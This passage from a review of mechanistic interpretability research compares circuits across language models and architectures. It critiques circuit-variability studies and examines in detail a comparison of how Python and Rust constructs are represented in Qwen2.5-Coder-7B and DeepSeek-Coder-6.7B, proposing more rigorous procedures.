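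Wang and colleagues obtained the results in the Mamba column by patching. Layer 17's memory had the largest effect on the answer, and layer 20's had the next largest, though considerably smaller. Within layer 17, only the input at the position of "wrote" mattered much, which means the model writes "Lovelace" into memory one token late. The researchers call this delay the "off-by-one" motif, and an early look at IOI suggested that Mamba does the same there. Mamba's design doesn't require the delay, since the model could write "Lovelace" into memory immediately, and the researchers don't know why it happens.

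The two models share a mechanism at a general level, since both join neighbouring tokens, store the pair and look it up later. Planning an intervention requires more detail. Someone who relied on what works in transformers and corrupted the activations at "Lovelace" in layer 17's memory input would miss the position that matters in Mamba. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as qualitative, and it rests on a single Mamba model. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports substantive differences between such architectures on artificial retrieval tasks and uses them to explain where each one succeeds and fails.

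### Where the circuits part ways

Circuits also differ between transformers. In GPT-2's circuit for IOI, some heads lower the probability of names that have already appeared and that the model is about to predict. These heads hurt GPT-2's performance because they suppress the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found heads of the same type in Pythia, where they help by suppressing the wrong name. Matching the two circuits by role alone would count these heads as a similarity, even though ablating them would improve GPT-2's performance on this task and worsen Pythia's.

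*Beyond Patching* (2026) found that GPT-2 small concentrates the numerical greater-than task in two attention heads, whereas Pythia-160M spreads it over five heads and an MLP component in the last two layers. That MLP component is not specific to comparing numbers, since it affects subject–verb agreement at least as much. The paper found no such shared component in GPT-2 small. It compared only one model of each kind, and the two differ in training data as well as design.

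The models also differ in which changes to a prompt alter the circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. Their method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head involved, it searches for a small set of earlier contributions that the head needs to attend where it does, then repeats the search for the heads behind those contributions. The circuits fell into clusters. Changing the order of the names altered the circuit substantially in GPT-2, while lower-level changes of wording did so in Pythia-160M.

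A single "IOI circuit" for each model would average over these clusters. Researchers who used different mixtures of sentences could then report different circuits for the same model, and a comparison between models could depend on the choice of sentences. Franco and colleagues also found that models reuse the same components for IOI in different languages, but that the information passing between those components is often specific to the language. Comparing only the components can therefore miss differences in the information that passes between them.

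*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports the most dramatic contrast, but it is harder to accept. Venkatesh ablated heads, starting with the most damaging, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance. For induction, the count was 22 in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but two to six in three Qwen2.5 models. For IOI, it was two to five in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the vectors they copy from.

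That sharing makes the counts hard to compare. Six or seven heads in these Qwen models depend on each shared set of vectors, so removing one set affects them all, while removing a head in Pythia affects only that head. The decisive head for IOI is also in the first layer of the two larger Qwen models, as is the decisive head for factual recall. Lad and colleagues' deletions showed that models can hardly function without their first layer, so a first-layer head that two unrelated tasks both need may be doing something that all text requires. The control for IOI ablated heads in middle layers, which doesn't rule this out. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models with and without it.

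That study finds no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, which plainly looks like a problem with the test. The same model copies a token from an earlier sequence with at least 92.9% accuracy in the experiments described next. Those experiments repeat five tokens before the one to be copied, while Venkatesh repeats only one, which is a much weaker cue.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

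Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much circuits can differ when the mechanism is presumably the same. The task was pure copying. A prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The conditions differed only in how common the words were in Pythia's training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. ACDC extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

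Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, and the circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models. Both results suggest specialised circuits, but the gap in overlap was small (0.013 to 0.032), about as large as the variation between repeated extractions. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions for the same band, but a circuit did practically as well on the prompts of another extraction as on its own.

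To test whether the differences between the bands' circuits affected accuracy, the team started with a strict core of edges present in all five conditions. They then added the edges that distinguished one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. If the added edges were specialised, they should mainly improve accuracy on their own band.

| Model | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Accuracy that these edges recover alone | Gain on other bands, relative to own band |
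|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

The edges helped the other bands almost as much as their own band, while the same number of random edges added only one to three percentage points. As models grow, their circuits look more specialised (second column) but behave less so (last column), which Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization".

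The reported finding that a shared core recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance applies to edges found in at least three of the five conditions, and to models with at least 160 million parameters. The strict core recovers far less, as the table shows. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if several routes do the same job, few edges will appear in every circuit, though most circuits will draw on the same pool.

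The choice of evaluation can hide all of this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the method selected. An early head in Pythia-1.4B has hundreds of outgoing connections, so selecting one of them adds all the others to the evaluated circuit. Under this coarser evaluation, the accuracy of the strict core rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, from roughly 0.12 to 0.97. This makes a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect and hides differences in quality between incomplete circuits.

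### How far the result reaches

Different circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms if one mechanism often yields different circuits, and here it nearly always does. Across the five models, two circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.37 to 0.79. An overlap of 0.4 between two conditions is therefore about what one should expect even if the computation is the same. It would be evidence of a difference only if repeated extractions within each condition overlapped much more than that.

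I would not go as far as the title, though.

Circuits for rare words in Pythia-1.4B reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, but fully interchangeable circuits would transfer well in both directions. They also swapped activations between frequency bands and found that the model's answer followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. They made the swap late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the activations may already contain little besides the answer.

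The tests also lack a positive control. Showing that they can detect a real difference would require a second way of doing the same task, which the team could not find. The team tried a variant with reversed copying, but the model scored 0% on it. The results therefore show convincingly that different circuits *can* implement the same computation, but not how the tests would respond to different computations. All the comparisons are also within single models, on a task without semantic content.

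Circuit overlap can predict something about behaviour, unlike the differences between Pythia's frequency bands. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) extracted circuits from 13 models for sums written in digits and in words. The circuits for digits and for English words had an average overlap of 0.145, against about 0.005 by chance for circuits of that size. Models with more overlap were better at sums in English (r = 0.75) and in Spanish (r = 0.58), though the trend in Italian was not significant. Good models may reuse their arithmetic circuit when the sum is in words. Alternatively, a model that can't do the sum may have no circuit for it, so the extraction returns noise.

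### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can be perfectly reproducible and still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from attention heads and MLP blocks and then from single MLP neurons. Each circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts.

When circuits were made up of heads and blocks, about 89% of a typical prompt's circuit recurred across the task, but ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. When circuits were made up of neurons, each task depended far more on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits, but only about 4% of a prompt's circuit recurred.

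Simple counting explains much of the first result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of them contains about 23. Its EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two circuits of 23 MLP blocks must share at least 20, whatever the tasks are. Finding that two models both rely on "mostly MLP blocks" for a task is therefore not evidence that they share a mechanism for it.

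The extraction method affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits extracted for the same task by EAP-IG and by relevance patching had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If one paper used EAP-IG on Llama and another used relevance patching on Qwen, the differences between their circuits could come entirely from the methods.

Better methods may not fully remove the ambiguity. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's outputs without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. The dispute over matrices and cosets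 in the previous section is a practical example of this ambiguity.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models A and B complete IOI sentences in the same way. Given these results, extracting one circuit from each and looking at the differences won't do. A sounder procedure is to measure the variation inside each model first:

1. Use the same sentences for both models, with each name order and wording analysed separately, and confirm that both models can do the task.
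2. Extract at least three circuits per model from fresh samples of sentences, and keep the edges that appear in most of them. Repeat this with a second extraction method.
3. Run each circuit on the sentences behind the others from the same model, keeping only the selected edges. If they all work, their structural differences are noise for this purpose.
4. Extract a circuit for an unrelated task as well, and set aside any component whose removal damages both tasks.
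5. Assign roles to the remaining components with tests fixed in advance, such as how much attention a head pays to the correct name. Apply the tests to every head in the model, because a head missing from the circuit may be a backup.
6. Ablate each role in both models, with the same kind of replacement, and compare the effects with the spread found within each model.

If three circuits extracted from model A contain between two and six name movers, finding five in model B is not evidence that the models differ. If ablating the name movers lowers accuracy by 55 to 65 percentage points in A and by 10 to 20 in B, the models probably differ in how much they depend on that role, unless B has backup heads that take over. Ablating the backups together with the name movers would test this. Attributing the difference to architecture or data would still require several seeds of each model.

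Repeating the extraction is feasible for small models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours per circuit, from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. For much larger models, testing a few roles directly by intervention may be more practical than extracting the full circuit.

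## A full case: Python and Rust in two code models

Wilam's *What, Where, and How* separates content from organisation more explicitly than any study discussed so far. It compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, two language models trained mainly on program code, and concludes that universality is "a property of representational content, not of computational organisation". Code suits this comparison because a programming language's grammar already lists its constructs, so researchers don't have to decide which features to look for.

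### The method and its origin

Wilam developed the method two months earlier on a much smaller model. In *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026), he asked whether a model that reads a "for" loop responds to the loop or only to the word "for". The model was an eight-layer Python transformer that OpenAI had released with *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trains transformers with most of their weights set to zero. The method has five steps:

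1. Write many prompts that contain the construct, and vary everything else, such as the names of variables and the objects that the loop runs over.
2. Record the output of the MLP block in every layer at the last token of each prompt. Count an entry of this vector as active if its absolute value exceeds a threshold.
3. Keep the entries that are active whatever the context. Call this set A.
4. Do the same with "checker" prompts, in which the keyword appears without the construct, for instance inside a string or a comment. Call this set B.
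5. Calculate the concept fraction, |A \ B| / |A|, which is the share of A that does not also respond to the bare keyword.

If 100 entries are active for every "for" loop and 70 of them are also active for the bare word, the concept fraction is 0.30.

In the sparse model, all 106 Python concepts had a non-empty set A at each of nine settings. The concept fraction was much higher for syntax than for builtins, which are ready-made objects and functions such as "print" and "len". At the highest threshold, in layer 5, it was 62.5% for six keywords that form a complete statement by themselves ("break", "import" and the like), 58.2% for 18 other syntax constructs, and zero for 34 builtins. The method accounts for some of this contrast. It isolates a builtin by keeping only what remains active across all kinds of surrounding syntax. Wilam notes that this removes the builtin's role in any particular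 context "by design", leaving mostly a response to the word.

### Two languages in two models

The later study applies the method to 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts in both models. It uses 50 prompts per set for each concept and context, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Question | Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Rank correlation of concept fractions between the models | 0.638 for Python, 0.673 for Rust | (same figures) |
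| Where | Layer at which the average concept fraction peaks | 19 for Python, 17 for Rust | 6 to 7 for both |
| How | Size of set A for the six single-statement Python keywords | Sharp spike at layers 2 to 3 | Nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, then a smooth rise |

The two models' training data probably overlapped, although they had different developers and Wilam describes them as trained independently on different data. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* that they continued training a general language model, using public GitHub code created before February 2024. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *DeepSeek-Coder* that they trained theirs from scratch on public GitHub code created before February 2023. Both teams filtered the code by similar rules. Much of DeepSeek's training code was therefore probably in Qwen's training data, so agreement between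 the two models could come partly from shared text.

### How much the rank agreement shows

A rank correlation is 1 if both models put the concepts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Wilam reports that chance would produce his correlations less than once in ten million tries. That calculation treats all orders as equally likely, but the concepts fall into groups with very different averages.

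| Group | Concepts | Mean concept fraction, Qwen | Mean concept fraction, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, single-statement keywords | 6 | 0.314 | 0.144 |
| Python, other syntax | 18 | 0.090 | 0.151 |
| Python, builtins | 34 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| Rust, module and similar keywords | 6 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Rust, other syntax | 15 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Rust, objects | 36 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

Suppose that both models ranked all 24 Python syntax concepts above all 34 builtins and agreed on nothing else, so that the order inside each group was random. The two groups' average ranks would then differ by half the number of concepts, N/2. With a concepts in one group and b in the other, the expected rank correlation is

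3ab / (N² − 1) = (3 × 24 × 34) / (58² − 1) ≈ 0.73.

This is higher than the 0.638 that Wilam found, so agreement on a single distinction, which the method helps create, could produce the whole Python result.

The real groups may overlap somewhat, which would lower the expected correlation. If a randomly chosen syntax concept outranks a randomly chosen builtin with probability p in both models, the expected correlation is 0.73 × (2p − 1)². This equals 0.638 when p is about 0.97. At p = 0.9 it falls to 0.47, and the models would have to agree within the groups to reach 0.638. The published averages aren't enough to calculate p, but they suggest limited agreement within syntax, because single-statement keywords score more than three times as high as other syntax in Qwen but slightly lower in DeepSeek.

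Calculating the correlation separately for the 24 syntax concepts and the 34 builtins would settle the question. The paper does not report these figures, but its code release, *Atlas2x2*, includes the sets for each concept, so anyone could calculate both correlations without running either model.

Rust gives stronger evidence because its three groups have similar averages in both models, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.673. For Rust, the order of individual concepts seems to be similar in both models.

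It is less clear what this agreement reflects. Both models received the same prompts, and the method reads only the last token. Checker prompts place the keyword in strings, comments, names and dictionary keys, so they may often end differently from prompts that contain the real construct. Any network that registers such endings would show a difference between A and B, and the size of the difference would vary by concept in the same way in both models. This is a serious possibility because Wilam's own probes distinguished the two kinds of Python prompt with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 of Qwen's layers, including the earliest, where the model has done little processing. Running the pipeline on untrained copies of both models would show how much of the ranking comes from the prompts.

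The study also lacks a ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation between models that noise would allow. If Wilam split the prompts in half and the two resulting rankings within one model correlated at only 0.8, the correlation of 0.638 between models would rise to about 0.80 after correcting for noise (0.638/0.8). The agreement may therefore be stronger than it appears, so not all the missing controls would weaken the result.

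### Whether the two models really use different layers

Wilam gives the gap between the models as 12 to 13 layers in both languages, but the peaks he reports match that figure only for Python. The models also differ in their number of layers, so the gap needs converting to relative depth.

| Language | Qwen's peak, 28 layers | DeepSeek's peak, 32 layers | Gap in layers | Gap as a share of depth |
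|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 19 (68% of depth) | 6–7 (19–22%) | 12–13 | 46–49 points |
| Rust | 17 (61% of depth) | 6–7 (19–22%) | 10–11 | 39–42 points |

The difference remains after the conversion. It spans two fifths to half of the network, much more than the one-layer shifts that Trott saw between seeds of a small Pythia model. Within each model, the peak is also at about the same depth for both languages. This is further evidence that the difference is real, since random error would be unlikely to put the peak there twice.

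But the peak may depend on the scale of each model's activations as much as on where the model processes code. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a layer with larger values will have more entries counted as active. If the entries of an MLP output were normally distributed around zero, the share with magnitude above the threshold on a single prompt would be 1% for a standard deviation of 0.2, 32% for 0.5, and 80% for 2.

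Scales do differ that much in other models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured residual stream vectors at five layers in three language models and found them 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. Over those layers, their length grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J and 8.8-fold in Llama. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) report that it grew by one to two orders of magnitude over the depth of seven models, four of them from the Qwen3 family. Both studies measured the residual stream rather than the MLP output, and neither included Wilam's two models. Even so, their results make it unsafe to assume that 0.5 means the same thing in layer 6 of DeepSeek and layer 19 of Qwen.

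The concept fraction is sensitive to how many entries exceed the threshold. When nearly all do, A and B both contain almost everything and the fraction falls towards zero. Wilam reports that this happens in Qwen's late layers. When very few do, the fraction depends on a handful of entries and can vary widely. For example, 4 out of 10 gives 0.40, while 300 out of 2,000 gives 0.15. DeepSeek's average peak is at layers 6 to 7, but its sets for the six single-statement keywords are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, so for at least those six concepts the peak falls where there is almost nothing to measure.

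*CSP-Atlas* justified the threshold by arguing that the sparse model's MLP outputs contain genuine zeros, so a cut reflects real structure instead of dividing a dense distribution arbitrarily. This justification does not apply to Qwen and DeepSeek, which are dense. The results on the sparse model also held across nine settings, whereas the later study found usable structure at only one of the three thresholds it tried. At 0.001 the sets were trivially full, and at 0.1 the concept fractions were close to zero.

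Another problem is that Wilam counts each entry of the MLP output as a "neuron", but an MLP's neurons are the units in its hidden layer. Qwen has 18,944 hidden units per layer and DeepSeek has 11,008, while their MLP outputs have 3,584 and 4,096 entries. The outputs are added directly to the residual stream, which can be rotated without changing what the model computes. For example, if an output of length 1 in Qwen lies along one coordinate, one entry exceeds 0.5. If a rotation spreads the same output evenly over all 3,584 coordinates, each entry is 0.017 and none exceeds 0.5. Training may still give some coordinates a special role, but the number of active entries is less meaningful than the number of active hidden neurons would be.

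A simple test would be to set the threshold separately for each layer, for example so that the same share of entries is active in every layer. If the peaks stayed near layers 19 and 6, the difference in location would be much more convincing.

Even then, "where" would depend on how the researcher defines a language's neurons, and definitions that sound similar can lead to opposite ends of the network. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) analysed neuron activity for 11 programming languages and English. Language-specific neurons were mostly in the bottom layers, but those exclusive to a single programming language tended to be in the top layers.

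Wilam's comparison also uses different standards for content and location. He judges content by whether the models put the concepts in a similar order, but location by whether one average peak falls at the same layer. It would be fairer to compare order for location too, by checking whether concepts that peak early in Qwen also peak early in DeepSeek. If so, the models would process the concepts in a similar order but at different layers.

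### Whether the circuits grow differently

The evidence on how the models compute comes from the number of active entries in each layer. Wilam summarises these counts with an early-bias score, which compares a circuit's size in early layers with its size in late layers. Circuits for the six single-statement keywords score 0.73 to 0.90 in Qwen and 0.05 to 0.11 in DeepSeek.

The measurements differ clearly, but the size of each set depends directly on the threshold. If Qwen's MLP outputs were larger in scale at layers 2 and 3, the sets there would be larger whatever the model was computing. Scale alone would not explain why only these six Python concepts have the spike in Qwen, but the position of the last token might. A prompt for "break" can end on or near the keyword, whereas a prompt for a "for" loop has to continue into the loop's body.

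Wilam also sorts all the concepts by the shape of their growth, with labels such as "two-phase" and "build and hold". The labels match across the two models for 88.6% of Python concepts and 85.1% of Rust concepts, which fits poorly with the conclusion that the models differ in how circuits grow. If these figures are taken at face value, the six keywords are an exception to a general pattern of agreement.

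Agreement on labels can be high by chance, though. Suppose that there are two labels and each model gives 90% of concepts the same common one. Labels assigned independently at those rates would agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of concepts. An observed 88.6% would then be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The labels do seem to be lopsided, at least in part, since just two Rust concepts in Qwen are two-phase. Wilam gives no chance level. His percentages are also impossible for the full lists, because no whole number of concepts out of 58 comes to 88.6%, or out of 57 to 85.1%. He presumably calculated them on different sets of concepts, which the paper does not specify.

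Both results concern how much is active at each depth, which is closer to a question about location, so they provide little evidence about mechanism. Two models could build up their representation of a loop at the same rate but by different steps, and models that use the same steps could still differ in rate.

### Differences between the languages

Concept fractions for Rust are 2.9 times those for Python in Qwen and 2.1 times in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes a keyword a less ambiguous sign of its construct. But these ratios depend heavily on Python's 34 builtins. Based on the group averages above, leaving out builtins and Rust's objects reduces the ratios to about 1.7 in Qwen and 1.5 in DeepSeek. The models had also seen different amounts of each language. Python makes up 15.12% of Guo and colleagues' code data and Rust 0.08%, so it is hard to separate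 the effect of Rust's design from the effect of its rarity.

Wilam then compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs, such as Python's "def" and Rust's "fn", which both define functions. For each pair, he counted the concept-specific entries that the two languages shared and divided by the size of the smaller language's set. This overlap averaged 0.387 in DeepSeek and 0.199 in Qwen. Every pair passed his cutoff of 0.10 in DeepSeek, and all but function definition passed in Qwen.

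The cutoff needs to be compared with the sharing expected by chance. If two sets are drawn at random from the same entries, the fraction of the smaller set that also appears in the larger one equals, on average, the larger set's share of all entries. If DeepSeek's sets each cover 30% of the entries and Qwen's each cover 15%, chance alone would produce sharing of 0.30 in DeepSeek and 0.15 in Qwen, and DeepSeek would appear to share twice as much. The order of the seven pairs is more informative because it does not depend on the overall size of the sets in each model. The rank correlation between the models, calculated from the published values, is 0.79. With seven pairs, a correlation that strong occurs by chance about one time in 20, so this is modest support for shared content.

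Nine Rust concepts in Qwen, including "Enum", "Option", "Copy" and "Debug", form a cluster. Their sets of entries overlap by 0.535 on average at layer 14, compared with 0.112 for random groups of nine. Wilam interprets the cluster as Rust's type and trait system (a trait is a set of methods that types implementing it must provide), which the text of the code does not explicitly mark.

That interpretation is doubtful because "Default", "Display", "Hash" and "Read" are also traits, but they ended up in a different group, along with the keyword "trait" itself. Wilam's significance test is also unfair because it compares random groups with groups suggested by clustering the same data. A fair null would repeat the clustering on shuffled data.

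He did not detect the cluster in DeepSeek and counts this as a difference between the models. But he looked at layer 14 there too, which is seven or eight layers past DeepSeek's reported peak. He himself argues that layer numbers do not carry over between models, so he should have searched DeepSeek's other layers.

### Ablations in one of the four cells

To check that the selected entries matter, Wilam set them to zero in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the target token. If a concept's entries matter, zeroing them should have a larger effect on prompts with the real construct than on checker prompts, and this difference should be larger than when a random set of the same size is zeroed. He ran this test only for Python in Qwen.

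| Concept | Entries removed | Layer | Difference, concept's entries | Difference, random entries | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | Pass |
| Try | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | Pass |
| While | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | Pass |
| Assert | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | Pass |
| Function definition | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | Marginal |
| For | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | Marginal |
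| Break | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | Fail |

Four of the seven pass clearly, at layers close to Qwen's peak. The effects are small, since a difference of −0.054 means the target's probability fell by about 5% more on the real construct. A more serious problem is that results for the random sets range from −0.066 to +0.066, so removing arbitrary entries can have a larger effect than removing any concept's own entries. Each concept would need many random sets to show how often one has at least as large an effect as the real set. Removing the entries of concepts with fewer than about 20 had no measurable effect, although probes could still identify those concepts. Wilam acknowledges that his method misses information spread over many weakly active entries.

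He says he left out DeepSeek because its gradual growth provides no clear peak layer for such a test. That is hard to reconcile with using a peak at layers 6 to 7 as evidence of location. Ablating DeepSeek's entries at layers 6 to 7, and then at about two thirds of its depth, would test the claim directly.

### From two models to a third

If the difference in peak layers survives a better threshold, then code models do not all have their clearest syntax signal at the same relative depth. But two models are too few to show that code models in general share content, or to identify what causes a difference. Wilam leaves the cause open by using "model-determined" for whatever distinguishes the two training runs, whether data, design or random seed, and he limits all his claims to these four cells. He also notes that both languages are imperative, meaning their programs are sequences of commands,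 so the results may not extend to other kinds of language.

He more boldly proposes that each model has its own coherent style. Qwen's is late and sharp, with tight clusters and little sharing between languages, while DeepSeek's is early and smooth, with looser clusters and more sharing. He counts six independent measurements that fit this account. One of them, the agreement on growth labels, measures the two models together, so it cannot distinguish them. The other five all come from sets defined by the same threshold, and a difference in activation scale could affect all of them.

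The account can be tested on a third model, where the depth of the peak, the shape of growth, the tightness of clusters and the amount of sharing should vary together. For example, a model with an early peak should also have smooth growth and more sharing. One matching model would be weak evidence, because if each of the four traits were equally likely to take either form, independently of the rest, a model would match one of the two styles by chance one time in eight. Three new models would all match by chance only one time in 512.

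The sparse model in *CSP-Atlas* offers a partial comparison. Its signal for single-statement keywords peaked at layer 5 of 8, close to Qwen's relative depth, but its circuits grew and then shrank, which fits neither style. This is a weak objection because the model is tiny, sparse and trained only on Python.

A better design could begin with the same two models. The original extraction took about 24 GPU-hours for all four cells, so repeating it with changes is cheap:

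1. Record the hidden neurons of each MLP block, and count the same share of them as active in every layer.
2. End the concept and checker prompts on the same token.
3. Run the pipeline on two separate halves of the prompts to obtain a ceiling, and on untrained copies of the models to obtain a baseline.
4. Report rank correlations within each group of concepts, for peak layers as well as for concept fractions.
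5. Ablate in both models, at both models' peak depths, with at least 100 random sets for each concept.

Finding the cause of any remaining difference requires new training runs. One could train two small designs with five seeds each, all on the same text with equal amounts of Python and Rust. These ten runs would show whether the peaks lie further apart between designs than between seeds of the same design.
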